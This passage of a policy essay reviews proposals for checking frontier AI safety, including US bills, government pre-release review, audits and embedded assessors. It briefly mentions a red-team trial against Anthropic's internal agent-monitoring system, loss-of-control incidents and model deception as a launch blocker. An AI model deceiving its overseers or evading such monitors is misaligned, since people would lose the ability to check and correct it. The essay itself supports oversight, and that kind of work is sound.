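The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the federal proposals. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House in July 2026, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would require large developers to publish a framework, explain any major change to it within 30 days and pay for an annual compliance audit. As the Foundation for American Innovation points out, only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would face a tougher check. A licensed verifier would assess whether their safety measures are adequate, as well as whether they follow them.

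The July text comes close to requiring a demonstrated effect. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction and been ignored. This gives verifiers a reason to care about results, but also to protect themselves by listing every fault they can think of, as the makers of prescribing software do with drug warnings. A developer who receives 400 recommendations could easily miss the important one.

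The FRONTIER Act defines "safe enough" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can measure either well, so verifiers would have a lot of discretion. Their independence was evidently a concern when the bill was drafted. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the Government Accountability Office would report on verifiers' independence every year.

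Trahan's November revision sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. It leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have overridden new state laws on auditing. The revision would still disappoint the groups that signed a September letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. They want enforceable government standards and mandatory independent audits.

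Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer reports that the act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This procedure could stop a release, but it doesn't ensure that the approvers will recognize a dangerous model, so Congress would also need to know what share of dangerous models they catch.

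Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced the SAFE AI Act in November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and it is still a discussion draft. Transformer reports that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Liability depends on results, so good paperwork would not excuse a developer from paying for harm. But it applies only after the harm, and the largest disasters could cost more than any company can pay. If courts began to accept a published framework as a defence, the process Edelman described would start again.

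| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly asks for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | In force | A procedure |
| AI Act Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | A system design and a procedure |
| California SB 53 | In force | A document, and conduct that matches it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved in 2026 | A document and an annual audit |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, in use | Documents and a procedure |
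| FRONTIER Act | Bill, revised in November | Evaluations, with a power to block models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Evaluators inside companies, and liability for some harm |

No law in force requires anyone to show that a review improves outcomes. For the gravest risks this is partly unavoidable, since nobody can count catastrophes that did not happen. Legislators could still ask for catch rates, or for more reports of near misses, which are more common than disasters and so let a regulator learn sooner. The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York laws count some kinds of incident only if they cause actual harm.

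### When the government does the reviewing

A regulator's review can be as much a formality as a company's. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) objects in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the government has published no criteria for the scheme and plans to keep the framework secret.

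Government action affected releases that summer. An export control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks. But without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether these interventions prevented harm. Developers can still tell customers that their models completed the review, which gives them protection from blame even if the reviewers found nothing because they barely looked.

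De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. She also proposes letting developers release a model when the review deadline passes, unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it. That would protect developers from arbitrary delay, but if the agency is short of staff, models could be released before their reviews are finished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem with a release check in OpenAI's proposal for federal law, which would bind companies only "in proportion to" the testing agency's capacity. The yearly figures should therefore include how many reviews the agency had finished by the deadline.

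### Compliance reviews by outsiders

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that an independent party check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The reviewer might read internal documents and interview staff. A modest review would cost and disclose little, while a more ambitious one would give the reviewer more information and tell the public more. The paper acknowledges that such reviews can create security risks, cost money and damage a company's reputation.

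A compliance review could catch a developer that promised to run a test and didn't. It would have been a good way to check OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o update, to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. But the reviewer takes the developer's framework as given. If the framework requires senior staff to "consider" test results, a reviewer who finds minutes of a meeting about them has to report that the company complied.

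The developer would normally choose and pay the reviewer, and it would prefer a reviewer who just reads the meeting minutes over one who also asks difficult questions about them. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the reviewer itself. It could also require each report to list the rules that were too vague to check, so that vagueness counts against the developer.

### Frontier AI auditing

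An audit goes further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Those standards include the law and industry best practice, so an auditor could say that a developer's framework is too weak. Auditors would see confidential material, such as training details and records of internal decisions, and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on.

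The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which the paper equates with the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second level gives auditors more access and covers the whole company, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet reach the top two levels. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. If the level of each audit were stated, the public could see whether a company had passed an easy audit or a hard one.

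Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". This is more likely because developers pay their own auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers in the US, so an auditor that earned equal fees from each would risk a fifth of its income by offending one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that researchers urgently look for other ways to pay auditors. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

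Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that test AI or might sell audits, so they could gain from the proposal. Their case for outside scrutiny is still strong, but legislators should ask for evidence that audits find faults. The auditor of auditors could provide this evidence by planting faults in a volunteer developer's systems or records and counting how many each auditor finds. Without such tests, it might only check the auditors' paperwork.

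Audits also go out of date, because a developer might change a model or its safeguards a week after the auditor leaves. The paper suggests that each finding include the conditions under which it holds and expire when they change, with automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

### Assessors inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent assessors work inside a developer, usually at its offices, with access similar to that of its employees. Nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already have inspectors on site. The main advantage is that assessors could examine how a developer uses AI internally, which they can't do by sending questions to a finished model.

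In a trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. A check on documents can't produce this sort of result. In a second trial later that year, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

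The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded assessors. Under the Charnock proposal, assessors would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information, but assessors would keep editorial control and say whether a removal affected their conclusions. A named executive would have to respond to the findings, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board. The paper expects the most serious concerns to go to the government eventually.

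An assessor who eats lunch with the staff every day learns things that an annual visitor wouldn't. She may also come to share their assumptions, or avoid a finding that would make her unwelcome. Rotating assessors would help, though each new one would need time to learn the systems. Staff also have to feel free to talk to an assessor, and some at OpenAI may not after the dismissals in October.

As long as embedded assessment is voluntary, the developer can end it, which limits how independent an assessor can be. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that the law should require independent monitors at every AI company. One possible way to fund them is the system used for American national banks. The banks pay fees to a federal agency, which employs the examiners and assigns them, so a bank pays for its examination without choosing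 the examiner.

Regulators could test whether embedded assessors are effective by recording each finding, what the developer changed in response and how long the change took. If a developer fixed nothing for a year, the review would be ceremonial, however much access the developer gave.

### What bank supervisors and prosecutors ask

Supervisors in two older fields have had to distinguish checks that work from those that exist only on paper. In banking, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance in 2011 on the models that banks use to set prices and judge risk. The agencies called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Those people need incentives to object, the competence to do it well and enough influence to be heard. The agencies replaced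 the guidance in April 2026, but its criteria are still useful.

The guidance also asked banks to analyse what happens when staff override a model. If the overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. To find out, a bank has to compare the results with and without the overrides, which the pharmaceutical company never did. As with override rates, an examiner who only counts challenges will encourage trivial ones.

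US prosecutors use the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* to help decide how to treat a company that has broken the law. They assess whether the company's compliance programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. The department wants to distinguish a working programme from a "paper program". Prosecutors may ask whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff objected. An AI regulator could ask the same about releases, and OpenAI could cite GPT-6.1 Astra as an example.

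The department does not treat misconduct as proof that a programme failed, which is sensible because even a good review misses things. But prosecutors usually ask their questions after the damage is done, and a company that expects leniency for a good programme has a reason to make its programme look good. Their best questions would be more useful if a supervisor asked them every year.

### Requests worth making

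An organization that measures its review step and finds that it catches 10% of errors has created evidence against itself, so few will measure voluntarily. A regulator can address this by requiring the same measurement from every organization and, after a first bad result, requiring the organization to fix the review without treating the result as an offence. The regulator should still penalize organizations that hide the result or leave the review unchanged.

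An outsider should choose the samples and the seeded faults. Apollo Research's secret set of attacks was convincing because Anthropic could not prepare for it.

| What to ask for | What it tests | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per reviewer per day, and how long a proper check takes | Whether a proper review is possible | A few hours, since most of the figures already exist |
| An expert's re-examination of 300 randomly chosen approvals | How many errors get past the reviewer (if none of the 300 is wrong, the rate is probably below 1%) | About 50 hours at ten minutes each |
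| Results from at least 59 seeded faults | The catch rate (if reviewers find all 59, it is probably at least 95%) | Weeks to design realistic faults, less for later rounds |
| Outcomes of low-stakes cases that skipped the review at random | Whether the review improves outcomes | High, since some errors will get through and results may take months |
| The release plan from before testing, with each later change and its cause | Whether a safety review alters a release | A few hours per release |
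| The finding that would stop a release, and who would act on it | Whether a bad result could matter | One page, written before testing |

A regulator could ask every organization for the items that take little effort to provide, and require the random comparison only when the answers suggest a problem or the system decides a very large number of cases.
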